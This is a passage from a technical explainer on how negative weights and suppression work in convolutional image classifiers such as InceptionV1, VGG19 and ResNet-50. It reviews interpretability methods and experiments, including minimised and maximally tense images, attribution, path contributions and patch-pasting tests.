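The car detector in layer mixed4c also depends on layout. Windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom excite it. *Visualizing Weights* illustrates this by running feature visualisation separately on the weights at each position, which produces pictures of windows above pictures of wheels. These pictures show positive weights more clearly than negative ones, because a pattern with a negative weight is only missing from the image. The paper explains the detector as an assembly of parts and doesn't give its negative weights a separate role.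 A negative weight from wheels at the top would make sense as a check on the arrangement, in which case it would be evidence against wheels in that position rather than wheels in general.

### Gabor filters and their negatives

The first layer of InceptionV1 contains many Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes of a given orientation. In this network and other vision models, they almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If one filter computes u before the ReLU, its partner computes −u (ignoring biases), so together they output the positive and negative parts of u as ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u). Each filter misses edges at some offsets, where its own pre-ReLU value is negative, and its partner responds to those.

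The second layer contains units that resemble the complex cells of the visual cortex. They respond to an edge of a given orientation largely regardless of its exact position or which side is dark. They do this by weighting both filters in a pair positively, which gives |u| if the weights are equal. This layer is a 1×1 convolution, so each filter has a single weight to each unit, with no spatial pattern to interpret.

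These pairs are the best evidence that a network uses two rectified channels to represent one signed quantity, which is the premise of the opposite-sign reading. However, the minus signs are in the weights from the pixels to the filter. The "negative" filter's weight to the complex unit is positive, so the filter is a detector in its own right and does not suppress anything within this circuit.

### A procedure for one channel

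These cases suggest a way to examine a single channel, in four steps.

1. Find out what the channel detects, from its visualisations, photographs and synthetic images, before looking at its outgoing weights.
2. Record the signs of its weights to all its targets, position by position. A channel with a mixture of signs is probably an ordinary detector that different targets use differently.
3. Look for a mirror-image partner in the same layer. If the partner exists, put both channels on the same scale and compare their weights to the same targets. Opposite weights support the opposite-sign reading. Equal weights count against it, because the target then ignores which end of the axis is present.
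4. Check whether the targets, and especially the suppressed ones, have a theme. If the channel's own pattern is something that they could plausibly mistake for theirs, it is probably ruling that pattern out. A set of suppressed targets with nothing in common points towards interference.

The strongest weights into mixed3a 110, a high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1, come from the fine-texture and coarse-texture groups. They mostly excite on the left and inhibit on the right, or the reverse, so the channel detects a change of texture across a vertical line. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, so the signs of its stored weights need no correction.

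The signs of the high-low frequency detectors' outgoing weights depend on the target. Detectors of texture change across a vertical line strongly excite mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries between objects. The double-boundary detector mixed3b 314 receives positive weights from these detectors where its pattern includes a boundary and negative weights where the object should continue without a break. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* interprets the negative weights as indicating the absence of a boundary.

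The family also includes mirror-image channels, which respond to the same line with the fine texture on the opposite side. Both polarities excite mixed3b 345 about equally. mixed3b 314 also depends on the angle of the line and hardly at all on which side has the fine texture. So when these channels inhibit a target, they do it as a pair, and the opposite-sign reading fails for them even though each has an opposite.

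The targets share a theme, since eight of the twenty channels in mixed3b with the largest weights from the family help detect boundaries. But the ranking ignores the sign of the weights, so it can't show how many of the twenty are mainly suppressed. The most reasonable conclusion is that mixed3a 110 is an ordinary detector of texture changes, and that the negative weights from its family suppress a target when a boundary appears where the target's pattern should be continuous. If so, removing those weights should make mixed3b 314 respond more strongly to objects with a break in the wrong place.

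### What the weights leave out

The published circuits cover a small and favourable selection of the 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues state in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that they chose their curve detectors for clean weights. *Visualizing Weights* adds that every unit has a long tail of small weights, which were impractical to examine but might be important. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits the Circuits articles with giving "strong visual intuition", which seems the right level of praise because the method relies mainly on drawings.

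Channel labels can also mislead, because some channels respond to several unrelated things. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As *Zoom In* points out, a weight between two channels with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. A negative sign could be correct for one of them and harmful for the rest. There are also features that no single channel represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It found curve detectors at orientations between those of the known channels. The weights between individual channels would not show which of these features suppress one another.

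Even with perfect labels, the weights don't show how often two channels are active together. The −3 in the worked example would therefore be the same whether it prevented thousands of mistakes or none. One way to find out is attribution on photographs, which researchers have tried on one of the same curve detectors.

A negative weight can also mislead when its channel is always active. Suppose the channel's activity lies between 9 and 11 on every image and its weight to the target is −1. It then subtracts about 10 from the target's input every time. Adding 10 to the target's bias would offset nearly all of this, so most of the "suppression" is a threshold that training happened to put in a weight. Only the variation between 9 and 11 depends on the image. The useful measure is therefore the weight multiplied by how much the channel's activity varies, which requires running the network.

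### Suppression in a network that plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) goes a step further and removes some of the weights in question, in a different kind of convolutional network. This network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. It is recurrent, meaning that it keeps an internal state, which it updates several times before each move. Many of its channels hold a plan. For example, high activity in the "box-right" channel at a square represents a plan to push a box on that square to the right. To check these labels, the researchers altered the activity of the box-movement channels, and the network took the alternative action they were aiming for in 86% of cases.

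The network extends its plans with kernels that spread activity from one square to the next, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so the plan spills over into squares where it should stop. Taufeeque and colleagues found that channels marking the targets, together with the part of the network that encodes the board image, add a negative contribution there and cancel the spillover. Because this contribution carries information about the board, it is closer to ruling out an impossible move than to cleaning up a side effect, though the arithmetic resembles the latter. The evidence is a breakdown of the contributions to one channel, and the researchers don't report removing these particular inputs.

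The researchers tested a second kind of suppression, in which channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so that the strongest direction suppresses the others and the network settles on one path. This inhibition applies only to short-term plans. Separate long-term channels can store a different direction for a second box that will cross the same square later. On a level with two equally good routes, both plans began with similar activity, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the "box-down" and "box-right" channels to zero, both plans stayed active. They found the same mutual inhibition in four more networks trained from other random starts.

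Because this network uses tanh and sigmoid functions instead of ReLU, its channels can have negative activity, and a positive weight that carries negative activity suppresses the channel it feeds. Obstacles produce negative activity in the plan channels. The same kernels that extend a good plan carry this negative activity back along a bad plan and erase the plan.

The test of mutual inhibition has the form that *Zoom In* recommended, a prediction from the weights followed by an edit. But the level was specially built with two matching routes, and the edit removed whole kernels, including any positive entries in them. The test doesn't measure how often the agent would fail on ordinary levels without this suppression.

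## Images that suppress a unit, and images that excite and suppress it at once

The weights into a unit show which channels can lower its activity, but not which images make them do so. One way to find such images is to run feature visualisation in reverse, optimising an image to minimise the unit's pre-activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) briefly mention this idea in *Feature Visualization*. They write that optimisation normally produces one extremely positive example of what a unit responds to, and that with some creativity it can also produce a very negative one.

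### Minimising a unit

At each step of the search, a program computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's pre-activation, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program has to use the pre-activation because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. If it used the ReLU's output, the search would stop once that output reached zero, since small changes to the image would no longer affect it.

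Without further constraints, such a search tends to produce high-frequency noise that affects the network strongly but never occurs in real life. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe several remedies, such as blurring the image at each step, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and requiring the image to keep its effect after small shifts and rotations. One can also search a collection of photographs for those that give the unit its lowest pre-activation. These are realistic, but they may contain things that merely accompany whatever suppresses the unit.

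In the first layer, the maximally inhibiting image is roughly the maximally exciting one with its colours inverted. Before the ReLU, a first-layer filter computes w·x plus a bias, where w is the filter's weights and x is the pixel values measured from mid-grey. Among images of a given overall contrast, this value is highest for the image proportional to w and lowest for the image proportional to −w.

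This stops working in later layers, because their inputs come from ReLUs and can't be negative. To suppress a unit there, an optimiser can at best silence the channels with positive weights and strongly activate those with negative weights, which may detect any kind of feature.

### Why a very low value may mean little

In the interpretability workshop paper *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should not treat minimisation as the counterpart of maximisation. ReLU passes large positive values on to the next layer but turns every negative value into zero, so training does not favour large negative values.

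The way training works supports this. Suppose a unit's pre-activation on some image is −5. Changing it to −6 or −4 leaves the output at zero and the network's error unchanged, so training on that image doesn't adjust the unit's incoming weights. If another image drives the same unit to −500, the more negative value is a by-product of weights learned from images where the unit was active.

In the worked example z = ReLU(2a − 3b), the pre-activation is lowest, at −3, when b is active and a is inactive. A minimised image would therefore show b's pattern alone. It would correctly identify b as a suppressor, but the negative weight would make no difference to the unit's output on that image, because the output is already zero when a is inactive.

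When a unit has several suppressors, a minimised image can also emphasise the wrong one. Suppose a third channel, c, has a weight of −1, and that in photographs c often occurs with a but b never does. Then only c offsets a's excitation in photographs, but the minimised image will still show b most prominently because b has the larger negative weight.

Minimised images still have some value despite this objection, because the weights they reveal are real and may matter on other images. Hesse and colleagues defend minimisation on the grounds that the least activating patches also lower a unit's response when inserted into photographs. The objection is also weaker for biological neurons with an elevated baseline firing rate. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) examines both the most and the least activating images for such neurons.

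### Can people predict what suppresses a unit?

Hamblin and colleagues tested their view of minimised images on 48 people. They took 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1: the first convolutional layer, a middle one and a late one. The features came from k-means, a method that groups similar data points into clusters, rather than from the network's individual channels. Participants saw images that excited a feature and used them to predict which other image would excite it and, separately, which would inhibit it.

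Participants could predict the exciting images in all three layers. They predicted the inhibiting images significantly better in the first layer than in the middle and late layers (p ≈ 10⁻⁵).

This counts against the opposite-sign reading as a general account of later layers. If the inhibiting image were the other end of an axis, people who had seen one end should have had a fair chance of guessing the other, as they did in the first layer. The result is less informative about the remaining readings. It may make sense for a setter unit to exclude a spaniel's snout, yet few people would guess that from pictures of setters. An image that suppresses a unit because of interference would be just as hard to guess.

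Earlier experiments used minimised images as clues. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people maximised and minimised images of a unit and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly. Photographs that strongly activate a unit helped people more than synthetic images did.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that, for units in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network processes synthetic visualisations along very different paths from natural images through most of its layers. If the same is true of minimised images, they may reveal sources of suppression that photographs rarely activate. That is a reason to look for suppression in photographs, and to examine what contributes to the pre-activation as well as its final value.

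### Splitting a response into excitation and suppression

The method that Hamblin and colleagues propose starts with an attribution vector, S. One chooses a target unit with pre-activation z and an earlier layer with activities hᵢ, where each i stands for one channel at one position. The entries of the vector are

Sᵢ = hᵢ · ∂z/∂hᵢ.

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which z changes when hᵢ changes. If the earlier layer feeds directly into the target, the gradient is the weight, so Sᵢ is the activity times the weight. Sᵢ is zero when channel i is inactive, however large the weight. A negative Sᵢ means that channel i is active in this image and lowers z.

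The next step is to add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately:

E⁺ = sum of all positive Sᵢ,

E⁻ = sum of all negative Sᵢ.

For these sums to account for the unit's response, the entries of S should add up to its activation, a property called completeness. Hamblin and colleagues check this before interpreting the two sums. Completeness fails when one traces the attribution back to the pixels, and in networks with batch normalisation.

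The reason for such failures lies in the constants that a network adds along the way. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, z is a linear function of the earlier activities plus a constant c, so

z = E⁺ + E⁻ + c.

If m = ReLU(h − 4), z = 2m and h = 10, then m is 6 and z is 12. The gradient of z with respect to h is 2, so S is 2 × 10 = 20. S is 8 more than z because it leaves out the bias, which contributes 2 × (−4) = −8 to z.

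Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from every channel, which acts as a bias and can be large. An attribution traced back to the pixels picks up constants from every layer it passes through. A pixel value of zero is also ambiguous, because it may mean black or grey depending on how the programmer scaled the image. Zero activity in a rectified channel has a more natural meaning, which is that the channel did not detect its pattern.

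### Maximally tense images

An image is maximally tense when E⁺ and E⁻ are both large in magnitude, meaning that it strongly excites and strongly suppresses the unit at the same time. The worked example has no constant, and the entries of S are 2a and −3b. Letting b also take the value 0.5 gives the following cases.

| Image | E⁺ | E⁻ | Pre-activation | Output | Output without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
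| Maximally exciting (a = 1, b = 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximally inhibiting (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly tense (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Maximally tense (a = 1, b = 1) | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppression makes a large difference only when E⁺ and E⁻ are both large, so tense images are better than minimised ones for studying its function. Hamblin and colleagues say that without its negative weights, the unit would wrongly activate on its maximally tense images.

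The constant c complicates this slightly. If c is −5 and E⁺ is 2, the unit is silent even without suppression, so a large E⁻ doesn't change its output. A unit with a high threshold can therefore look tense on many images that wouldn't have made it fire anyway.

Tense images are easy to overlook because their pre-activations are often unremarkable. The fully tense image in the table has a value of −1, so it would appear in neither the list of highest values nor the list of lowest. A blank image, with a value of 0, would rank close to it. Zimmermann and Loho's pairs of activities distinguish the two images.

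Running this calculation on many photographs would also show how often excitation and suppression of a unit coincide, which the weights leave open.

### A curve detector under tension

The curve detector mixed3b 379 in InceptionV1, whose average pre-activation is about −200, is a good test case because researchers know so much about it. *Curve Detectors* reports that its lowest values come from images of curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. Its maximally inhibiting images are therefore easy to understand, even though the unit is some way into the network. They show what lowers the unit's value, but not whether it would have fired without the suppression.

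A single pre-activation also can't show which part of an image caused it. Many of the photographs that most excite this unit are of clocks, so someone who saw only those might conclude that it detects clocks. Cammarata and colleagues used attribution to rule this out. They multiplied the activities in the previous layer, mixed3a, by the weights to the curve detector, which gave one number for each channel at each position. For units behind a bottleneck, this product is exact only for a given set of active bottleneck units.

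Attributions for each position can distinguish two kinds of tension. In the first, excitation and suppression come from different positions. A photograph might contain a matching curve on the left of the unit's field of view and an opposing curve on the right. A complete circle is a simple example, since it contains curves of every orientation. The unit adds the evidence from all positions, so the opposing curve lowers its response to the matching one.

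This kind of tension is compatible with the opposite-sign reading. The two ends of an axis can't both be active at one position, but one can be active on the left and the other on the right. For example, a dark bar on a light background has opposite edges on its two sides, because brightness falls at one and rises at the other.

In the second kind, excitation and suppression come from the same position. A mirrored pair of channels can't explain this, so some pattern at that position must activate two other channels, one with a positive weight to the target and one with a negative weight. The pattern could share some properties with the preferred curve and differ in others.

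Drawn angles come close to this case. When Cammarata and colleagues showed the unit two straight lines meeting at a corner, it responded if one line matched the tangent of its preferred curve. They describe the other line as inhibitory. The unit responded most strongly to the angles that looked most like its preferred curve, and its response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

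*Curve Detectors* also reports that the curve detectors in mixed3a have "echoes", weak responses to curves rotated by 180 degrees, and that those in mixed3b do not. The negative weights from opposing early detectors could account for the difference by preventing echoes at a single place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late detector has a weight of 2 from the early detector of its own orientation and −1 from the opposing one. An opposing curve activates the opposing early detector fully, at 1, and produces an echo of 0.3 in the matching one. Then E⁺ is 0.6 and E⁻ is −1, so the late detector does not activate. Without the negative weight, it would respond to the wrong curve at 0.6. The negative weight would prevent this false response, but it is less clear whether to describe that as ruling out an opposing curve or as cleaning up a flaw in the early detector.

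### Turning attributions back into pictures

A list of several thousand attributions is hard to read, and a heat map shows only where the excitation and suppression are. To show what the relevant patterns look like, Cammarata and colleagues applied feature visualisation to the attributions. They optimised an image to activate the upstream units in proportion to the absolute value of their influence on the curve detector, so the image included patterns that suppressed the detector as well as patterns that excited it.

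With absolute values, a viewer can't tell positive attributions from negative ones. The attribution inversion of Hamblin and colleagues keeps them separate by splitting a photograph's attribution vector into its positive and negative parts and producing an image for each. For a photograph with a matching curve on the left and an opposing one on the right, the first image should show the matching curve and the second the opposing one. When excitation and suppression come from the same place, both images should have structure there.

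Inverting one photograph explains a unit's response only to that photograph. A unit may respond to several kinds of image, and different things may suppress it in each. Averaging the attributions over all of them would blend these cases, and positive and negative entries could cancel. Hamblin and colleagues therefore also introduce an attribution atlas, a single visualisation of the various ways images can excite or inhibit a unit. It can show whether a particular kind of suppression accompanies a particular kind of excitation, which a single minimised image can't.

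Both tools share the weaknesses of feature visualisation. The optimiser has to fill in details to make a picture, and the viewer has to decide what it depicts. This is a bigger problem for suppression in late layers, where the human experiment suggests that people have little basis for expecting one pattern over another.

### What tension leaves undecided

Large opposing sums show that a unit was excited and suppressed at once, but not why training produced the suppression. In the earlier noise example, which recovers s by subtracting d from s + d, setting s = 1 and d = 100 gives E⁺ = 101 and E⁻ = −100. The image is extremely tense, yet the suppression only removes noise. Hamblin and colleagues point out that interference between features in superposition produces the same pattern of attributions as a maximally tense image.

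A suppressing channel that is always active, and so works mostly as a threshold, can also make every image seem to excite and suppress the unit at once. Subtracting each contribution's average over many images would remove this constant part.

Hesse and colleagues warn that attribution can be noisy, so a negative attribution does not by itself prove that a unit encodes the absence of something. The gradient in S also describes only how z responds to tiny changes around one image, whereas removing a channel is a large change that may switch other ReLUs on or off. This problem does not arise between adjacent layers, because a pre-activation is exactly linear in the layer before it. With more layers in between, the predicted effect of removing a channel is less certain.

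Hamblin and colleagues worked with an old network, InceptionV1. Their completeness check fails with batch normalisation, so finding tense images in the many later networks that use it requires a different way of assigning contributions.

### Contributions in a more recent network

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measure how much each hidden channel contributes to the highest class score in ResNet-50, an image classifier with batch normalisation. They note that activity times gradient is prone to noisy fluctuations, and their standard method is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients over small steps from a baseline image to the real one. The contributions then add up to the difference in output between the two images, apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps.

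In the earlier example, z = 2 ReLU(h − 4) with h = 10, the gradient is 0 for the first 40% of the way from h = 0 to h = 10 and 2 for the remaining 60%, so its average is 1.2. Multiplying this average by 10 gives 12, the correct value of z, whereas multiplying the gradient at the end point by 10 gave 20.

Melander and colleagues computed contributions for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each channel, they added up the positive contributions over all positions in an image, and separately the negative ones. In a single sum, a channel that contributed 5 at one position and −5 at another would have seemed to contribute nothing.

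In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened with depth, and channels in later layers came closer to contributing with a single sign. Melander and colleagues suggest that early features such as edges and textures are strongly correlated across neighbouring parts of an image, and that a channel needs both positive and negative contributions to remove these correlations. They compare this to cells in the retina, which respond differently to the centre of a patch and to its surroundings.

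If that explanation is right, much of the suppression in early layers removes redundancy, and a channel that mostly suppresses a class is more likely to appear in a late layer. But the signs here describe a channel's net effect on the final class score, which can differ from the sign of its weights because a channel can raise the score through two negative weights in a row. A contribution to one class score also doesn't show whether the other scores changed by the same amount.

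### Suppression along individual paths

The sizes of E⁺ and E⁻ also depend on how finely we divide the network, because completeness fixes only their total. Suppose a channel raises the target by 5 along one route and lowers it by 4 along another. If we count the channel as a whole, it adds 1 to E⁺ and nothing to E⁻, but if we count the routes separately, it adds 5 to E⁺ and −4 to E⁻. The same image can therefore seem to produce much more opposing excitation and suppression when we divide the network more finely.

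Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, give every path through a network its own score. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each layer. Its score is the product of the gradients along the path, averaged over images between a baseline and the real image, as in Integrated Gradients. Adding the scores of all paths through a unit gives that unit's contribution, and adding the scores of all paths in the network gives the change in the network's output from the baseline to the real image.

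Liu and colleagues' clearest example is a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits. One unit in its first hidden layer is very active on images of the digit 3 but contributes little to the score for 3. They examined the 16,384 paths between this unit and the score and found strong positive and negative effects that cancel. These opposing paths were about as strong as those through which the unit has a large positive effect on the score for 9 and a large negative effect on the score for 8.

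The cancellation was mostly invisible when Liu and colleagues grouped the paths by the units of the next layer, because the net effect through each of those units tended to have a single sign. They conclude that excitation and inhibition are "properties of paths, not units". This goes further than saying that a channel can have both positive and negative weights, because here one unit both raises and lowers the same output on the same images.

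The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In Liu and colleagues' largest test, on a network with twelve hidden layers, there were about 10²⁸. They therefore wrote an algorithm that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. It keeps an upper limit on the strength of each group of paths and always explores the most promising group first. The search is practical on a laptop, but it doesn't explain what the opposing paths are for.

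Finer paths also don't help when suppression shuts off a unit in the middle of the network. Suppose a unit m = ReLU(a − b) feeds z, with a = 1 and b = 2, so that b keeps m at zero. The gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero, so both a and b receive zero attribution for z. Integrated Gradients gives the same result if the baseline sets a and b to zero, because m stays inactive along the whole path from the baseline to the real image.

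One can find the suppression by analysing m itself, whose pre-activation has attributions of 1 from a and −2 from b. One can also use a baseline that contains a but not b. Relative to that baseline, the output of m falls from 1 to 0, and Integrated Gradients attributes the entire decrease to b.

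## Adding suppressing patterns to images

Attribution shows how an image's existing contents contributed to a unit's response. A more direct test is to add a pattern that should suppress the unit and check whether the response falls. Hesse and colleagues define encoded absence in terms of such a change, and they ran this test on every channel in the last convolutional layer of two image classifiers.

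### What counts as an encoded absence

Let x be the rest of the image, which stays fixed, and let C be 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A unit with activation z encodes the absence of the concept in that image if

z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0).

The definition is causal because its two sides differ only in whether someone has put the concept into the image. A correlation between the unit and the concept is therefore not enough. A "concept" here is any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way. Hesse and colleagues normally expect the patterns to share a meaning, such as "dog snout", but the definition doesn't require it.

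One can only approximate this comparison in photographs, because removing a snout means filling the gap with something else, which may itself affect the unit.

In the basic construction, shown in the worked example, a negative weight from a detector of the concept reduces a positive input. A bias is the most dependable source of that input because it adds the same amount on every image. An average over the previous layer also works if something in that layer is always active, which is usually true for photographs.

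Only the last connection needs a negative weight, so the layer before it can consist entirely of ordinary detectors. In a network that normalises activity across units, even that weight need not be negative. If the concept excites every unit except z, normalisation will lower z relative to the others. An encoded absence therefore refers to how a unit responds to images, which doesn't always depend on a particular negative weight.

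### Looking at images of other classes

Explanations of a class score usually start from images of that class, which hides encoded absences. A photograph of an Irish setter contains no spaniel snout, so an attribution computed on it can't show that a spaniel snout suppresses the setter score. Hesse and colleagues instead compute the attribution for the setter score on images of other classes, a method they call non-target attribution. If a spaniel's snout lowers the setter score, it will receive a negative attribution in a photograph of a spaniel.

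Their second tool is visualisation by minimisation, which Hamblin and colleagues consider misleading for later layers. In their image experiments, Hesse and colleagues search for real patches that give a unit its lowest value.

They first tried both tools on a small, hand-built convolutional network based on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how insects see motion. Fruit flies have neurons that rightward motion excites and leftward motion inhibits. An approaching predator grows larger in the fly's view, producing motion in several directions at once, which the fly needs to distinguish from motion in one direction.

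The network takes in two consecutive video frames. One channel in its first layer responds to left-to-right motion (L) and the other to right-to-left motion (R), and a ReLU follows each. The second layer has two outputs, averaged over the image:

L − R and 0.5L + 0.5R.

For the first output, standard attribution and the most activating patch showed only left-to-right motion. When attribution was computed on a sequence with motion in both directions, the right-to-left motion received a negative score, and the least activating patch also showed right-to-left motion. For the second output, the least activating patch had a value of zero, which is correct because nothing suppresses that output.

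The first output satisfies the definition, but L − R is also a signed quantity carried by two rectified channels, like the brightness difference across an edge. One could describe R as a detector that rules out motion in the wrong direction or as the other end of an axis of motion. Under either description, adding right-to-left motion should lower the output, so finding an encoded absence doesn't distinguish between them.

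### The green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained their second small network on 32×32-pixel images. Every image contained 8 to 12 pixels coloured with some mixture of red and blue, and half of the images also contained one green pixel. The task was to classify images by whether they had the green pixel. The network had two layers of 1×1 convolutions with two channels each, and no biases. Training didn't always succeed, so they reported the best of five runs.

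In the first layer, one channel learned to respond to red and blue and the other to green. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel. Red and blue pixels therefore kept this output positive unless a green pixel lowered it below zero. Adding a green pixel to images without one lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average. A method that searches for the smallest swap between two images that changes the prediction also identified the green pixel, but it couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence or absence.

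The weights to the other output, for "green pixel", had the opposite signs and different sizes. Red and blue pixels lowered this output, so by the definition it encoded their absence, even though they carry no information about the class. This is probably because the network has no biases. Without a bias, the output can be negative on an image without green only if other pixels lower it, and every image contains red and blue pixels. The negative weight from the red-and-blue channel then acts mostly as a threshold, as a bias would in a larger network. The definition does not distinguish this threshold effect from the suppression by green, which separates the classes.

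### Pasting patches into photographs

The main experiment used VGG19 and ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 validation images with the highest average activation over all positions. They pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average again. The suppressing patches were the eight pieces of real photographs that gave the channel its lowest values. Any pasted patch hides part of the image and creates unnatural edges, so they also pasted random patches as a control.

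In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least activating patch. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Pasting in the most activating patches raised the averages to 3.88 in VGG19 and 0.25 in ResNet-50. The edges of the patches can't explain these differences, since random patches have edges too.

The difference between least activating and random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches called tokens. For this model, they recorded the lowest activation among the tokens instead of the average, and found the effect in 615 of 768 units. They conclude that image classifiers systematically encode absences.

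The counts are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. The suppressing patches were chosen for their low values from a very large number of candidates, and any channel whose response varies between images will have some patches that lower its average more than a random patch does. This would be true even of a unit with random weights, about half of which are negative. The same test on an untrained network would show how much of the effect comes from training. Patches that strongly suppress a different channel would also be a useful comparison, since they are just as unusual but have no special relation to the channel being tested.

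Nearly every unit encodes the absence of something by that definition, so checking only whether a unit does so distinguishes very few units. It is more informative to check which patterns lower a unit's activation, by how much, and whether the drop changes anything later in the network.

It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from negative weights. A patch can lower a late unit's output by activating channels with negative weights or by failing to activate channels with positive weights. Some of the content in random patches will slightly excite the unit, so a patch with nothing relevant in it could produce a lower average than a random one. Pasting in plain grey patches would show how large this second effect is.

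### Suppressing a response or adding a negative number

Hesse and colleagues average each channel over all positions in the image. The averages can be negative, so they include values that a ReLU would set to zero. This makes the result ambiguous. The patch may weaken the channel's response to the object in the photograph, or it may produce negative values in its own corner without affecting that response.

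Suppose a channel has ten positions. An object raises two of them to 10, and the rest are at 0.

| Effect of the patch | Average before ReLU | Average after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2 | 2 |
| Two empty positions fall from 0 to −5 | 1 | 2 |
| The two object positions fall from 10 to 5 | 1 | 1 |

The average before the ReLU falls by half in both cases, but the next layer receives less activity only in the last row.

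The published figures give some indication of which case is more common. Hesse and colleagues repeated the test with the top 50 and the top 200 images for each channel. The last column here shows the difference between the two kinds of patch.

| Network and number of images | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 50 | 3.72 | 3.39 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
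| VGG19, 100 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 1.74 |
| VGG19, 200 | 2.25 | 1.98 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| ResNet-50, 50 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, 100 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, 200 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

The difference is nearly the same for the top 50 images as for the top 200, although the channels respond much more strongly to the top 50. The patches therefore seem to subtract a fixed amount, whatever else is in the image. If they weakened the response to the object by some fraction, they would subtract more from a strong response than from a weak one.

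The results for different patch sizes support the same conclusion. In VGG19, the difference is 0.70, 1.74 and 2.79 for patches of 32, 48 and 64 pixels a side. This is roughly proportional to the patch's area, as expected if each part of the patch contributed its own negative values. Part of a fixed subtraction could still occur at positions that respond to the object, because inputs to a pre-activation add up. But the patch is in a corner, so an added negative term probably explains most of the decrease. Measuring the activation after the ReLU, and only at positions away from the patch, would show whether this is correct.

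In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues measured channels at the last convolution in a block, before the network adds the block's output to its input. In the standard version of the network, batch normalisation also comes between that convolution and the next ReLU. An average of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the channel is almost inactive. If the normalisation has a negative scale for a channel, a patch that lowers the measured value will raise the normalised value.

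The same problem affects the comparison between layers. In the four stages of ResNet-50, from first to last, the least activating patches gave averages of 0.02, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.03, against 0.07, 0.45, 0.24 and 0.16 for random patches. Hesse and colleagues emphasise the ratios, which are large in the first and last stages and small in the middle, and suggest that the middle layers mainly build features out of things that are present. But the differences are 0.05, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.13, so the first stage stands out only because its average for random patches was already low. Ratios mean little for values that can be positive or negative, and the scale of the activations also varies between layers. Comparing the fall with the rise that the most activating patches cause in the same layer would put the stages on a common scale.

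### Do the patches change predictions?

Another experiment gives better evidence that suppression affects predictions. For every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the channel that contributed most to the prediction. They then pasted the eight patches that activated that channel least along the border of the image. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% when they used random patches.

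Suppression accounts for less than half of this effect. A patch that shows a German shepherd's head may lower a channel for another breed, but it also adds evidence for German shepherds. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment while preventing any unit's activation from rising above its value on the original image. The prediction then changed in 8.2% of cases with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones.

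The remaining gap of 4.7 percentage points is small, but it can't come from evidence for a rival class or from negative values that a ReLU discards, so at least some suppression reaches the final decision. Hesse and colleagues call the estimate conservative because they chose the patches to suppress only one channel per image. Even so, a pasted object can easily make suppression look more powerful than it is, as the contrast between 84% and 8.2% shows.

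### Suppression by related classes

Knowing which patterns suppress a channel may reveal more about its function than knowing only that some do. Hesse and colleagues looked for channels in ResNet-50 that contributed at least 5% of the total attribution for some class. For each channel, they compared the most activating patches from images of that class with the least activating patches from the whole validation set.

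In the examples Hesse and colleagues show, the suppressing patches come from closely related classes. One channel supports the class Border Collie, and patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it. They argue that this helps with fine distinctions. If part of a Border Collie's snout is hidden, the network can still be confident as long as it detects nothing typical of a Leonberger. Telling a dog from a car would depend much less on such exclusions.

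ResNet-50 also classified some of the suppressing patches on their own. In each of three example channels, it assigned at least one patch to a class related to the one the channel supports: eft (a young newt), German shepherd and squirrel monkey. The patches are therefore recognisable to the network and not just odd textures that happen to give low values.

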